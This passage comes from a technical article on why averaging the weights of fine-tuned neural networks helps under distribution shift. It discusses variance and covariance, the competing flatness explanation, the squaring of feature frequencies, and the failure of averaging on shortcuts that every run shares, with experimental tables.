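| Runs too alike | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.140 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Large bias | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.343 |

Averaging 20 varied runs removes 41 percent of the error. If the runs are too alike, averaging removes only 14 percent, and adding more runs cannot bring the error below 0.12. If the bias is large, averaging removes 0.057, as in the first row, but this is only 14 percent of the much larger error.

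The expected gain over a single network from averaging M networks is (M − 1)/M times the difference between variance and covariance. Since the covariance can't exceed the variance, the averaged network is expected to be at least as good as its members are on average, apart from the locality term, though it may be worse than the best member. The first few runs matter most, since five networks give 80 percent of the largest possible gain and 20 give 95 percent. DiWA's results on DomainBed roughly follow this pattern. With a linearly probed classifier, averaging five runs gave an accuracy of 67.1 percent and achieved three quarters of the gain from averaging 20, compared with the 84 percent the formula predicts. The match can only be rough because the formula applies to squared error, while the benchmark measures accuracy.

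### Variance is underspecification in numbers

The variance measures how much models trained the same way disagree, and this disagreement makes an underspecified pipeline unpredictable. In the example of cows and camels, suppose half of the seeds produce the program that uses only shape and the other half produce the one that uses only background. For a cow in a pasture, every run returns +1, so the variance is 0. For a cow in a desert, the runs return +1 or −1, so the mean output is 0 and both the squared bias and the variance are 1. If the runs are independent, the average of M programs has an expected squared error of 1 + 1/M, which falls from 2 for a single program to 1.05 for 20. Averaging 20 programs removes most of the variance but not the bias, because half of the seeds lead to the wrong feature.

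The example also shows a drawback of starting every run from the same weights. Gradient descent never changes the difference w₁ − w₂ in this program, so these runs all give the same output for the cow in the desert. Their covariance then equals the variance, and averaging doesn't reduce the error. Fine-tuned networks end up with different outputs, but whatever they all inherit from the pretrained network stays in the average.

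Networks that differ only in their seed may not vary enough for averaging to help. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) averaged networks trained with one recipe and up to four seeds. Averages of two networks gained 0.4 points over their members (95 percent interval −0.2 to +0.9), and the average of all four gained 0.3 points (−0.6 to +1.3). The test had only 743 items, so it could have missed a gain of half a point. The speech experiment described earlier showed that how much seeds matter also depends on the test data.

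### Variance and distance from the training data

Ramé and colleagues link the terms of their formula to the two kinds of shift. For the bias, they assume that the mean output is nearly correct on all inputs that can occur in training. The squared bias on new data then has two parts. Correlation shift contributes the squared change in the correct output for inputs that occur in both data sets. Support mismatch contributes the squared error of the mean output on inputs that could not occur in training. Averaging more networks reduces neither part. Ramé and colleagues confirmed on a data set of colored digits that weight averaging fails under correlation shift.

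They conclude that averaging works against diversity shift. However, diversity shift also causes support mismatch, so new inputs can increase both the bias and the variance, and averaging reduces only the variance. For example, a cow in a desert is a new kind of input with an unchanged label, and its squared bias is still 1.

To show that variance grows with distance from the training data, Ramé and colleagues use a measure of similarity between inputs called the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′). It is large if a training step on x′ strongly changes the network's output for x. In the kernel regime, an idealization of very wide networks, this similarity stays fixed throughout training and the network behaves like a Gaussian process, a statistical model with an exact formula for its variance. Suppose also that each training input has the same similarity λ to itself and almost none to the others.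 Then

variance(x) ≈ K(x, x) − Σ K(x, xⱼ)² / λ,

with the sum running over the training inputs xⱼ. Let K(x, x) and λ both be 1. A test image with a similarity of 0.6 to two training images and 0 to the rest has a variance of 1 − 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.28. If the two similarities are only 0.2, the variance is 0.92. The labels do not appear in the formula at all.

For the mean variance over a test set, Ramé and colleagues obtain

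(n/2λ) · MMD² + λ_T − (n/2λ) · β_T,

where n is the number of training inputs. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a standard measure of the distance between two data sets, based here on squared similarities. The other two quantities depend only on the test set. λ_T is the mean similarity of a test input to itself, and β_T is the mean squared similarity between different test inputs. For a given test set, the variance is therefore larger if the training set is farther away. Comparing two different test sets is harder, because λ_T and β_T change as well.

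Real fine-tuned networks only partly meet these conditions. Ramé and colleagues cite measurements in which different examples hardly interact at initialization, as the formula assumes, but form strongly interacting blocks by the end of training. Because the kernel changes during training, these networks are also outside the kernel regime. They sketch a fix that keeps one example from each block, so the remaining examples hardly interact. Training on less data usually increases variance, so the formula then gives an upper limit on the real network's variance. That limit rises with distance, but this does not prove that the variance itself rises, and Ramé and colleagues leave the full proof to later work.

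The formula also fits poorly with how model soups are made. In a Gaussian process, the variation comes from random starting values, but the networks in a soup share their starting point. If plain gradient descent fits a linear model perfectly under squared error, all runs from one starting point end at the same weights, regardless of the order of the examples. The variance between fine-tuned networks must therefore come mostly from factors the formula leaves out, such as nonlinearity, dropout and different learning rates.

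The evidence for the general claim is stronger than the theory, which still lags behind practice. Large pretrained classifiers fine-tuned by D'Amour and colleagues disagreed with each other about four times as often on the less familiar ObjectNet images as on ImageNet. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) calls the existing theoretical work on merging fragmented.

### Measuring diversity on OfficeHome

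Engineers can influence the covariance term most, by making the runs more varied. Ramé and colleagues tested its role on OfficeHome, again with art as the test domain. They averaged groups of two to nine networks, with each group drawn either from separate runs or from checkpoints saved every 50 steps in a single run.

They measured the diversity of two networks by dividing the number of errors only one makes by the number both make. This ratio is 0.38 for the pair of clip-art networks described earlier. The gain from averaging rose with the ratio, and it rose faster when more networks were averaged. The formula predicts the faster rise because the factor (M − 1)/M before the covariance grows from 0.50 for two networks to 0.89 for nine. A second measure, based on the networks' internal features, gave the same pattern, as did the experiments on PACS.

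Ramé and colleagues also compared different sources of diversity. Networks from two ordinary runs differed more than checkpoints from one run. Different training data, extreme settings, separate classifiers and different training objectives increased diversity further. But extreme settings and separate classifiers also make networks harder to average, so diversity helps only while the locality term stays small.

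Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, offer a theory of why averages of separate runs can beat averages of checkpoints from one run. They treat the loss near its minimum as a quadratic bowl and consider an average of K checkpoints from each of N runs. Its expected loss above the minimum is

B + V_within / (N · K_eff) + V_between / N.

B is the part of the error that comes from the position of the mean network. V_within comes from fluctuations during a run, and V_between comes from differences between runs that persist throughout training. K_eff is the effective number of independent checkpoints per run, which is less than K if the checkpoints resemble each other. The next table uses B = 0.04, V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.06 and K_eff = 8, and keeps B fixed for simplicity.

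| What goes into the average | Expected excess loss |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 0.140 |
| Several checkpoints from one run | 0.105 |
| One checkpoint from each of four runs | 0.065 |
| Several checkpoints from each of four runs | 0.056 |

In this example, the average of a single run can't fall below 0.10, however many checkpoints it contains. In Ramé and colleagues' terms, the persistent differences are part of the covariance between checkpoints of one run. On DomainBed, a moving average over one run gave three quarters of the gain of 20 runs, which suggests that fluctuations within a run were larger there than the persistent differences.

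Huang and colleagues tested the theory on a language model with 7.9 billion parameters during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They averaged either twelve checkpoints from one run or six from each of two runs, chosen from equally large pools. The two-run average was better at every comparable amount of training per run. When several runs shared the training budget of one, the advantage was small. The best average across runs scored 68.72 percent over all benchmarks, compared with 68.55 percent for the best average within a run.

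Huang and colleagues found that pairs of runs gained more from averaging when the main directions of their training paths were less aligned, with a correlation of −0.80 between alignment and gain. This agrees with the finding in *Model soups* that wider angles help. But they had first excluded runs whose training loss differed too much from the standard run's, and the pairs came from only five runs. The benchmarks covered ordinary knowledge, mathematics and programming, so the results support the role of diversity but do not show that it matters more on unfamiliar inputs.

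### Do averages work because they are flat?

The rival explanation is based on the flatness of the loss. A solution is flat if small changes to its weights hardly raise the loss. Suppose the training loss is cθ² for a single weight θ, and new data move the minimum by 0.1. The trained network stays at θ = 0, where the loss on the new data is 0.01c. This is 0.1 in a sharp valley with c = 10, but only 0.01 in a flat valley with c = 1. Buades and Lisani still described this explanation as the common intuition in October 2026.

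Cha and colleagues supported it with a theorem when they introduced SWAD. For losses between 0 and 1 and an unchanged labeling rule, they proved that with high probability

test loss < worst training loss within distance γ + ½ · divergence + confidence term.

The first term on the right is low for a flat solution. The divergence measures how much the distributions of training and test inputs differ, and the confidence term shrinks with more data. On PACS, Cha and colleagues measured how much the loss rose at various distances from each solution, and SWAD's solutions were the flattest in every case. Ordinary training ended near the edge of a flat region, while the averaged weights lay near its center.

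Ramé and colleagues raise three objections:

- **The flatness term does not depend on the shift.** In the theorem, flatness lowers the limit on the loss by the same amount whether the new data are familiar or not. It therefore can't explain why averaging should help more under a large shift.
- **An equally flat method does worse.** Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to lower the worst loss in its neighborhood. On OfficeHome, it reached solutions about as flat as those of a simple moving average, but the moving average was more accurate on art.
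- **More flatness does not improve the average.** Combining SAM with a moving average gave flatter solutions than either method alone, but accuracy on art did not rise.

The theorem is even weaker than the first objection suggests. If two data sets have no inputs in common, as is practically true of photographs and sketches, half the divergence is 1. The upper bound on the test loss is then above 1, the largest possible loss, so it holds for every network, flat or sharp. In the experiments, however, SWAD helped only modestly more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. On PACS, it gained 1.1 points on the image styles used in training and 1.8 points on the one left out.

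The comparison with SAM is less clear, because Cha and colleagues found flatter solutions with SWAD than with SAM. The two teams used different data sets, averaging methods and measures of flatness, so their results do not directly conflict. Experiments that combine the methods give stronger evidence, some of it from Cha and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Without SAM | With SAM |
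|---|---|---|
| DomainBed, single network | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| DomainBed, SWAD | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| OfficeHome art, single network | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| OfficeHome art, DiWA with 20 runs | 67.3 | 66.7 |

SAM helped single networks but made both kinds of average worse. Cha and colleagues suspected that SAM reduces the diversity of the weights, and Ramé and colleagues later found that checkpoints from a SAM run shared more of their errors. Cha and colleagues did not retune SAM when they combined it with SWAD, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy on DomainBed. But they did not retune CORAL either, and SWAD with CORAL did better than SWAD alone.

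Later work partly answers these objections. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, point out that SAM does not always choose the flatter solution. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.05 that rises to 0.30 nearby, and another has a loss of 0.28 that rises to 0.32. SAM chooses the first because its nearby loss is lower, although the second is much flatter. SAM is therefore a poor test of how much flatness can help. Their method, SAGM, lowers both the loss and its rise nearby. It found flatter solutions than SAM on PACS and scored 66.1 percent on DomainBed, still below SWAD's 66.9 percent.

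In *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) prove another upper bound on the test loss, with separate terms for flatness and shift. They argue that training cannot change the shift, so reducing the flatness term is still worthwhile. This is a good reason to seek flat solutions, but it does not explain why averaging works better than other ways of finding them. In *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) connect sharpness to how well a model tolerates a change in the data, the link that Ramé and colleagues found missing.

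Other results cast doubt on whether flatter solutions generalize better. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, used a measure of sharpness that is unaffected by rescaling the weights in ways that preserve the network's function. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, sharpness had either almost no correlation with test error or a negative one. They also tested fine-tuned CLIP and BERT models, and in several of their experiments sharper solutions had lower errors on shifted data. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found small networks whose flattest solutions fail even on ordinary test data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concludes that the relationship between flatness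 and performance on shifted data is still unclear.

The flatness and error-cancellation explanations are compatible, since an average near the center of a basin can lie in a flat region and also cancel its members' errors. But only error cancellation explains why averaging separate runs works better than averaging checkpoints from one run, and why SAM can improve each network while making their average worse. Flatness may still help a single network, as SAGM's gain of 2.2 points over ordinary training suggests. For networks that will be averaged, a training method that makes them flatter but more alike is likely to reduce the average's accuracy.

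## Which features survive averaging?

A weight average approximates a prediction ensemble. It usually does slightly worse than the ensemble on data like the training data, but often does better on shifted data. It probably does better there because averaging weights preserves the features that most runs learned and weakens the others more than averaging predictions does. This helps when the common features are the right ones, but they may not be.

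Wortsman and colleagues saw the pattern in random pairs from their search over CLIP networks, and again in the much larger ViT-G. With ViT-G, a greedy prediction ensemble practically tied with the greedy soup on ImageNet but scored 0.7 points lower on the shifted sets. Such gaps are small, and the weight average isn't always better. On DomainBed, the ensemble did slightly better when the networks shared a random classifier.

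### Two terms that pull in opposite directions

Wortsman and colleagues derived a formula for the difference in loss between the two methods. Take two networks and give the second a share of α in the combination. Then

soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ ½ α(1 − α) · (−L″ + β²V).

L″ is the second derivative of the soup's loss with respect to α, and β is the same confidence setting as in a learned soup. V is the variance, across labels, of the difference between the two networks' scores, weighted by the soup's label probabilities and averaged over the inputs.

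A negative result means the soup is better. L″ is positive if the loss forms a bowl between the two networks, so a more curved bowl favors the soup. V is never negative, so the second term can only favor the ensemble. V is small if the networks give similar scores or if the soup is confident. Suppose there are two labels, and the networks differ by 2 in their score for one and agree on the other. V is then 1 if the soup gives each label a probability of ½, but only 0.04 if it gives one of them 0.99.

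If the scores were exactly linear in the weights, the two terms would cancel, because the soup and the ensemble would be the same model. The difference therefore comes entirely from the network's nonlinearity. On fine-tuned networks, excluding those trained with the highest learning rate, the formula's values correlated strongly with the measured differences in loss and error. But explaining why the soup should gain an advantage on shifted data requires some idea of what the networks have learned, which the formula does not provide.

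### How averaging squares a feature's frequency

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, offer such an idea. They study reward models, which learn from preferences to score the outputs of another model, but their argument applies to any classifier with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input contains several features, and feature j appears as a vector close to y · zⱼ. The vectors zⱼ are at right angles to each other, so the features don't interfere. The network has two layers:

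- The first layer is a row of switches. Switch sⱼ is 1 if the run learned to use feature j and 0 if it did not. The layer adds up the features whose switches are on.
- The second layer multiplies this sum by a vector w. With unlimited training data, the best w is the sum of the vectors zⱼ for the same features.

A feature must pass through both layers to affect the output, so a single run returns about y · Σ sⱼ² |zⱼ|². Squaring a switch changes nothing, since it is either 0 or 1. Now let pⱼ be the fraction of runs that learn feature j. For a large number of runs,

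- prediction ensemble ≈ y · Σ pⱼ |zⱼ|²
- weight average ≈ y · Σ pⱼ² |zⱼ|²

The ensemble averages the models' outputs, and feature j contributes to a fraction pⱼ of them. In the weight average, the first layer sets switch j to pⱼ instead of 1, and the second layer multiplies the feature by pⱼ again. The table compares three equally strong features.

| Runs that learn the feature | Weight in the ensemble | Share of the output | Weight in the average | Share of the output |
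|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 60% | 0.81 | 76% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% | 0.25 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 7% | 0.01 | 1% |

The most common feature gains influence, and the least common nearly disappears. The difference between the two weights, p − p², is the variance of the switch across runs and a simple case of the gap between ensembles and weight averages.

The effect is weaker with few runs. For n runs, the expected weight is p² + p(1 − p)/n, so a feature that one run in ten learns has an expected weight of 0.055 in an average of two networks, compared with 0.01 in the limit of many.

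For networks with L layers instead of two, Ramé and colleagues expect a feature learned by a fraction p of the runs to keep p^L of its strength after averaging. This can't be literally true of deep networks. In a 50-layer network, a feature that 90 percent of runs learned would keep only about half a percent of its strength, and the average would perform far worse than the ensemble. Fine-tuned networks also share most of what they inherited from pretraining, so each run doesn't learn its features from scratch. The result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

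### Swapping a quarter of the labels

Weight averaging should reduce memorization if it weakens whatever only some runs learn and if each run memorizes its training examples in its own way. Ramé and colleagues tested this on reward models that learn to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, using labels from a large language model. They swapped the labels of 25 percent of the training pairs, fine-tuned several reward models on this data, and combined two at a time by each method. For shifted test data, they used 92,000 pairs of summaries written by different models from those that wrote the training summaries.

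The next table gives approximate accuracy ranges for one pair of reward models and their combinations. High accuracy on the swapped labels is bad because it means agreement with wrong answers.

| Data | Accuracy range | Weight average compared with ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | 45–49% | Much lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89–90% | Slightly lower |
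| Held-out pairs | 77–78% | Similar or higher |
| Shifted pairs | 71–72% | Higher |

The weight average does relatively better the further the data are from the training examples, as the theory predicts. It scored below the mean score of its two members on the swapped labels and above it on the other three sets. Other pairs of reward models followed the same pattern.

The gain on new data is modest, however. Accuracies on the shifted pairs all lay within about a point of each other, though Ramé and colleagues call the weight average "far better" there. Averaging also removed only part of the memorization. A reward model unaffected by the swaps, and as accurate on these summaries as on held-out ones, would match about 23 percent of the swapped labels, but the weight average in the table matched more than 40 percent.

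In this experiment, nobody knew how many runs had memorized a given example. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) controlled that number in *Fuse to Forget* by fine-tuning GPT-2 three times, each time on 3,000 news articles, 1,000 of which were the same in every run. Their memorization index is 1 for the original GPT-2 and lower for stronger memorization. Each fine-tuned model scored 0.22 on its own articles. The model with their averaged weights scored 0.24 on the articles that all three had seen, but 0.66 on those that only one had seen. It also predicted new articles better than any of the three, although not as well as the original GPT-2.

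### Relying a little on many shortcuts

Forgetting a shortcut might hurt accuracy on new data, because shortcuts often still work there, whereas forgetting a wrong label doesn't. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, argue that averaging helps for nearly the opposite reason: it spreads a model's reliance over many spurious features, so that no single one can do much damage.

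In their example, the training photographs show black dogs on a floor, cows with spotted fur on grass, and brown camels on sand. One network learns to use shape and background, and another learns to use shape and fur. The test photograph shows a brown dog on grass.

| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
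| Mean of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The mean of the two networks correctly predicts the dog, even though each network alone is wrong. Each shortcut favors a different wrong animal, so averaging weakens both errors, while the dog gets some support from both networks.

In the general model, every spurious feature matches the label in training. In the new data, each one independently breaks with probability q and then points to one of the three classes at random. Suppose each network uses two correct features and three spurious ones, with no overlap between networks. A single network fails if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, since that class then wins by three votes to two. Combining two such networks gives four correct features and six spurious ones, so a wrong class needs at least five spurious votes to win outright. In a simulation with q = 0.9, single networks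 were right 86.6 percent of the time, while their weight average and their prediction ensemble were both right 97.4 percent of the time.

To look for such cases in real data, Lin and colleagues applied WiSE-FT to CLIP and counted the images that the pretrained and fine-tuned models both misclassified but the averaged model classified correctly. Some of these corrections could be due to chance, so they also counted the images that both models got right and the averaged model got wrong. These new errors made up about 0.5 percent of every data set. The corrections were much more common, especially under distribution shift.

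These counts show that errors cancel, but not that spurious features caused the errors. Two models can each rank the right label second for many reasons, and averaging will often put it first. A better test uses shortcuts that the experimenter controls. Lin and colleagues added 32 colored patches to images of handwritten digits. In training, the color of every patch matched the digit. In the test data, each patch independently took a random color with probability q. A second version used the same color for all 32 patches, which left only one shortcut. The table shows percent accuracy for prediction ensembles at q = 0.8.

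| Networks in the ensemble | 32 separate shortcuts | One shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 62.0 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 63.5 | 27.7 |
| 16 | 64.9 | 27.8 |

With 32 shortcuts, each network relied on a different selection of patches, and combining the networks raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points. Combining them did not improve accuracy when there was only one shortcut. A model that looked only at color would be right 28 percent of the time, so these networks had apparently learned to ignore the digit's shape. Lin and colleagues did not test weight averages in this experiment, because they had no suitable pretrained network for these images.

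### An overconfident member

Errors cancel in the dog example only because the two networks are about equally confident. If the scores of the network that uses fur were three times as large, the mean would be 0.8 for dog, 0.3 for cow and 0.9 for camel, and the answer would be wrong. WiSE-FT is prone to this problem. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned CLIP model gave its chosen label an average probability of more than 70 percent, but only 37 percent of its answers were right. The pretrained model's confidence was much closer to its accuracy.

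As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose balanced averaging (BANG), which fine-tunes the model in a way that limits its confidence and then averages it with the pretrained model as usual. One way to limit confidence is label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct label, for example from 1 to 0.9, and divides the rest among the other labels. Another is Mixup, which trains the model on blends of two images and their labels. The table gives accuracy in percent for a medium-sized CLIP model.

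| Model | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning with label smoothing and Mixup | 82.9 | 56.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| BANG | 81.6 | 64.9 |

BANG gained 1.9 points over WiSE-FT on the shifted sets, but its fine-tuned model was also 2.8 points more accurate there than the ordinary fine-tuned model. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues kept the ordinary fine-tuned model and gave it less weight in the average. Accuracy rose from 63.0 to 64.1 percent, which they attribute to better-balanced confidence. However, giving the fine-tuned model less weight is the same as using WiSE-FT with a smaller α, and they chose the best α separately for each shifted set. The gain could equally come from staying closer to the pretrained model.

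Other results fit their explanation better. Flipping, rotating or recoloring the training images did not reduce overconfidence, and it raised the averaged model's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. BANG also corrected more of the errors that the fine-tuned model made but the pretrained model did not. It did so on 13.4 percent of the images, compared with 10.6 percent for WiSE-FT.

### Discarding features or collecting them

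The two explanations have the same mathematics. Ramé and colleagues took their simplified network from Lin and colleagues, who had already compared weight averaging with prediction ensembling for a pair of runs. In the weight average, a feature that both runs learned counts four times as much as a feature that only one learned, which is the p² rule for p = 1 and p = ½. In the prediction ensemble, it counts twice as much.

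The weight average therefore beats the ensemble if the networks share enough of the correct features and few of the spurious ones. In one simulation, each of two networks used 5 correct and 20 spurious features, and they shared 4 of the correct features and 1 of the spurious ones. The weight average was right 99.9 percent of the time and the ensemble 98.9 percent. In a similar simulation with no shared features, the two methods tied.

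Lin and colleagues conjecture that real networks resemble the first simulation, because there are many spurious features to choose from and few correct ones. They did not measure the overlap itself, but as indirect support they averaged the pretrained CLIP model with a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. The weight average beat the ensemble of the two on the shifted versions of ImageNet, but not on photographs of scenes, cars, textures and food, where fine-tuning on ImageNet had presumably taught the copy few useful features.

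Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging helps because it discards rare features, while Lin and colleagues argue that it helps because it collects them. In Lin and colleagues' model, even at q = 0.9, a spurious feature points to the right class 40 percent of the time and to each wrong class 30 percent of the time. Many such features, each with a small weight, together help predict the class, so discarding them would lose useful information.

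The difference matters most when there are many rare features. Suppose every run learns one correct feature, and 50 equally strong spurious features each appear in 10 percent of runs. In a prediction ensemble, the spurious features have a combined weight of 5, against 1 for the correct feature. In a weight average, their combined weight is 0.5. If the spurious features are noise on the new data, the weight average should do better. If they are still right more often than not, the ensemble may benefit from keeping them.

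An experiment could separate the two effects by fine-tuning networks from a shared starting point and planting some shortcuts in every run and others in only a few. It would then measure how strongly the weight average and the ensemble rely on each shortcut, and how their accuracy changes as the shortcuts become less reliable. If averaging works by discarding the rare shortcuts, its lead over the ensemble should be largest when those shortcuts carry no information. If it works by collecting them, removing them should lower its accuracy whenever they are informative.

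Zaman and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They inserted artificial words into film reviews and let a simple rule about these words determine the label in part of the training data. One rule depended on which of two words came first. They fine-tuned six copies of BERT, each with a different rule, until each copy followed its own rule at least 95 percent of the time. The weight average of all six followed each rule about as often as expected by chance, but it classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the individual copies did.

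Averaging may have discarded the rule or only reduced its weight. Either would produce this result, because the ordinary words in a review would usually outweigh a rule with a small remaining weight. Zaman and colleagues also found that different copies stored what they shared in similar weights and what they did not share in different ones. Averaging preserves a change that all copies made and shrinks a change that only one made, which would explain why the shared skill survived.

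### When the common feature is the wrong one

The fraction p measures how often training finds a feature, not how often the feature is right. Suppose 90 percent of runs learn to use the background, while two correct features, the shape of the head and the shape of the legs, each appear in half of the runs. For a cow in a desert, the two correct features have a combined weight of 1.0 in a prediction ensemble, which beats the background's 0.9, so the ensemble predicts a cow. Weight averaging squares the frequencies, which gives the correct features a combined weight of 0.50 against the background's 0.81, so the averaged model wrongly predicts a camel.

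Zaman and colleagues tested the simplest case of this by giving two copies of BERT one shared artificial rule and one separate rule each. Averaging their weights weakened the separate rules but preserved the shared one almost completely. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for reward models. If every reward model mainly rewards long summaries, their average probably will too.

Weight averaging has been compared with invariant learning, a family of methods that look for features whose relation to the label is the same in several environments. The comparison is weaker than it seems. Invariant learning can get evidence against a shortcut that works in one environment if it fails in another. Runs that differ only in their seeds and settings all learn from the same data, so the shortcut works in every run. Agreement among the runs shows that a feature is easy to learn from those data,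 and a shared starting point makes agreement even more likely.

Training each run on different data makes the comparison more accurate, because the runs may then learn different shortcuts. Zaman and colleagues tried this with two copies of BERT that classified tweets. In one copy's training data, men had written 80 percent of the positive tweets and 20 percent of the negative ones. The other copy's data had the same imbalance between young and old authors. The table shows how far each model's predictions differed between the two groups, where 0 means no difference. They chose the weights in the average using these measurements, with slightly different weights for age and gender.

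| Model | Gap by age | Gap by gender | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on the age imbalance | 0.185 | – | 87.7% |
| Copy trained on the gender imbalance | – | 0.122 | 87.2% |
| Weight average | 0.063 | 0.047 | 86.7–87.1% |
| One model trained on all the data | 0.099 | 0.033 | 89.4% |

Averaging removed more than 60 percent of both gaps with little loss of accuracy. But a single model trained on all the data was more accurate and had a smaller gap by gender, because combining the data sets diluted both imbalances. In the experiment with film reviews, combining the data did not weaken the rules, and a single model trained on all of it learned most of them. Training models separately and then averaging them is therefore most useful when each source has its own shortcut that the other sources do not contradict.

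## When does averaging leave underspecification unsolved?

Averaging can make the results of training more repeatable without making them correct. It doesn't remove a shortcut that every run has learned, and it may fail altogether when runs have learned very different rules. Even when averaging works, it produces a single network, so it loses the disagreement between runs that could have warned of an unfamiliar input. Finding the intended solution usually takes information that the training data lack.

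### Repeatable and right are different goals

In the example of cows and camels, suppose nine seeds in ten lead to the program that uses only background, and one in ten leads to the program that uses only shape. A single run then has a 10 percent chance of recognizing the cow in the desert. An average of 20 independent runs will almost certainly contain more background programs than shape programs, so its answer will be "camel" practically every time. Averaging therefore removes the arbitrary variation between repetitions, but also nearly all chance of a right answer.

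An experimenter could measure the first effect directly by repeating the whole procedure many times with new seeds, both with a single selected network and with averaging, and comparing how widely each set of results varies on stress tests. The DomainBed experiments come close to this on a small scale, as Ramé and colleagues repeated each method three times. The table gives their error margins, in percentage points, for networks that started from a linearly probed classifier.

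| Data set | Best of 20 runs | Moving average, best of 20 runs | Average of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | ±0.6 | ±0.3 | ±0.2 |
| VLCS | ±0.5 | ±0.4 | ±0.2 |
| OfficeHome | ±0.2 | ±0.3 | ±0.2 |
| TerraIncognita | ±1.8 | ±0.6 | ±0.6 |
| DomainNet | ±0.2 | ±0.0 | ±0.2 |

Averaging 20 runs narrowed the error margin across repetitions on the three data sets where it was widest. On TerraIncognita, it cut the margin to a third but raised mean accuracy only from 50.4 to 51.4 percent. This evidence is indirect, because three repetitions give a poor estimate of spread and each used a different split of the data. It suggests that averaging makes results more repeatable, sometimes with little gain in accuracy.

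### Every run learns the same shortcut

Ramé and colleagues tested an extreme case with ColoredMNIST, a DomainBed data set of colored handwritten digits. One label stands for the digits 0 to 4 and the other for 5 to 9. The color matches the label in 90 percent of the images in the first domain, 80 percent in the second and only 10 percent in the third. A quarter of all labels are flipped at random, so a network that reads the digits perfectly is right only 75 percent of the time. If the third domain is used for testing, a network that looks only at color is right on 85 percent of the training images and 10 percent of the test images.

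The table shows percent accuracy on the third domain. For the first column, the experimenters chose checkpoints and runs by their accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. For the second, they used labeled images from the test domain.

| Method | Selection on training domains | Selection on test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.3 | 21.5 |
| Simple moving average | 10.0 | 10.2 |
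| Prediction ensemble of 20 runs | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| DiWA, restricted selection | 10.0 | 21.5 |
| DiWA, all 20 runs | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| DiWA, all 60 runs | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 58.5 |
| Fishr | 10.1 | 58.9 |

The weight averages score almost exactly the same as a rule that uses only color. The prediction ensemble does no better, so loss barriers between the networks can't be the cause of the error. The networks share this error, so it is part of the bias term, which averaging leaves unchanged.

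The invariant learning methods IRM and Fishr did much better than averaging, but only when the experimenters used test labels to choose among the trained networks. The figures for IRM and Fishr also come from other experiments, in which ordinary training with the same kind of selection reached 28.7 percent. Without test labels, no method in the table exceeded 11 percent.

The failure on ColoredMNIST is structural, because color predicts the training labels better than shape does. But runs can also agree on a shortcut that the data do not favor. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) used colored digits with ten labels, where color and shape each predicted the label perfectly. On test images with random colors, an ordinary network was right 12.3 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. The paper attributes this to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent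 to settle on the simplest feature that predicts the labels.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, found the same with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Any one of the four was enough to predict the training label. Ordinary networks learned to use the digit. Their accuracy was 99.8 percent when only the digit was informative, and about 50 percent, the same as chance, when only one of the other pictures was informative.

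A task can be underspecified even when accuracy varies little between seeds, so a small spread is weak evidence that the data determine the solution. Teney and colleagues saw this in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images that tests tumor detection at hospitals absent from the training data. They kept the features of a trained network fixed and retrained only its final classifier. Accuracy at the new hospital barely changed with the seed, but it varied widely, both up and down, once they forced the classifiers to differ.

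Starting every run from the same pretrained network can make this problem worse, because every run may inherit that network's reliance on spurious features. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) shows that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove this reliance.

### Runs learn different rules

In language tasks, runs that start from the same pretrained model sometimes learn different rules. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned the same BERT model 100 times on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the classifier and the order of the examples.

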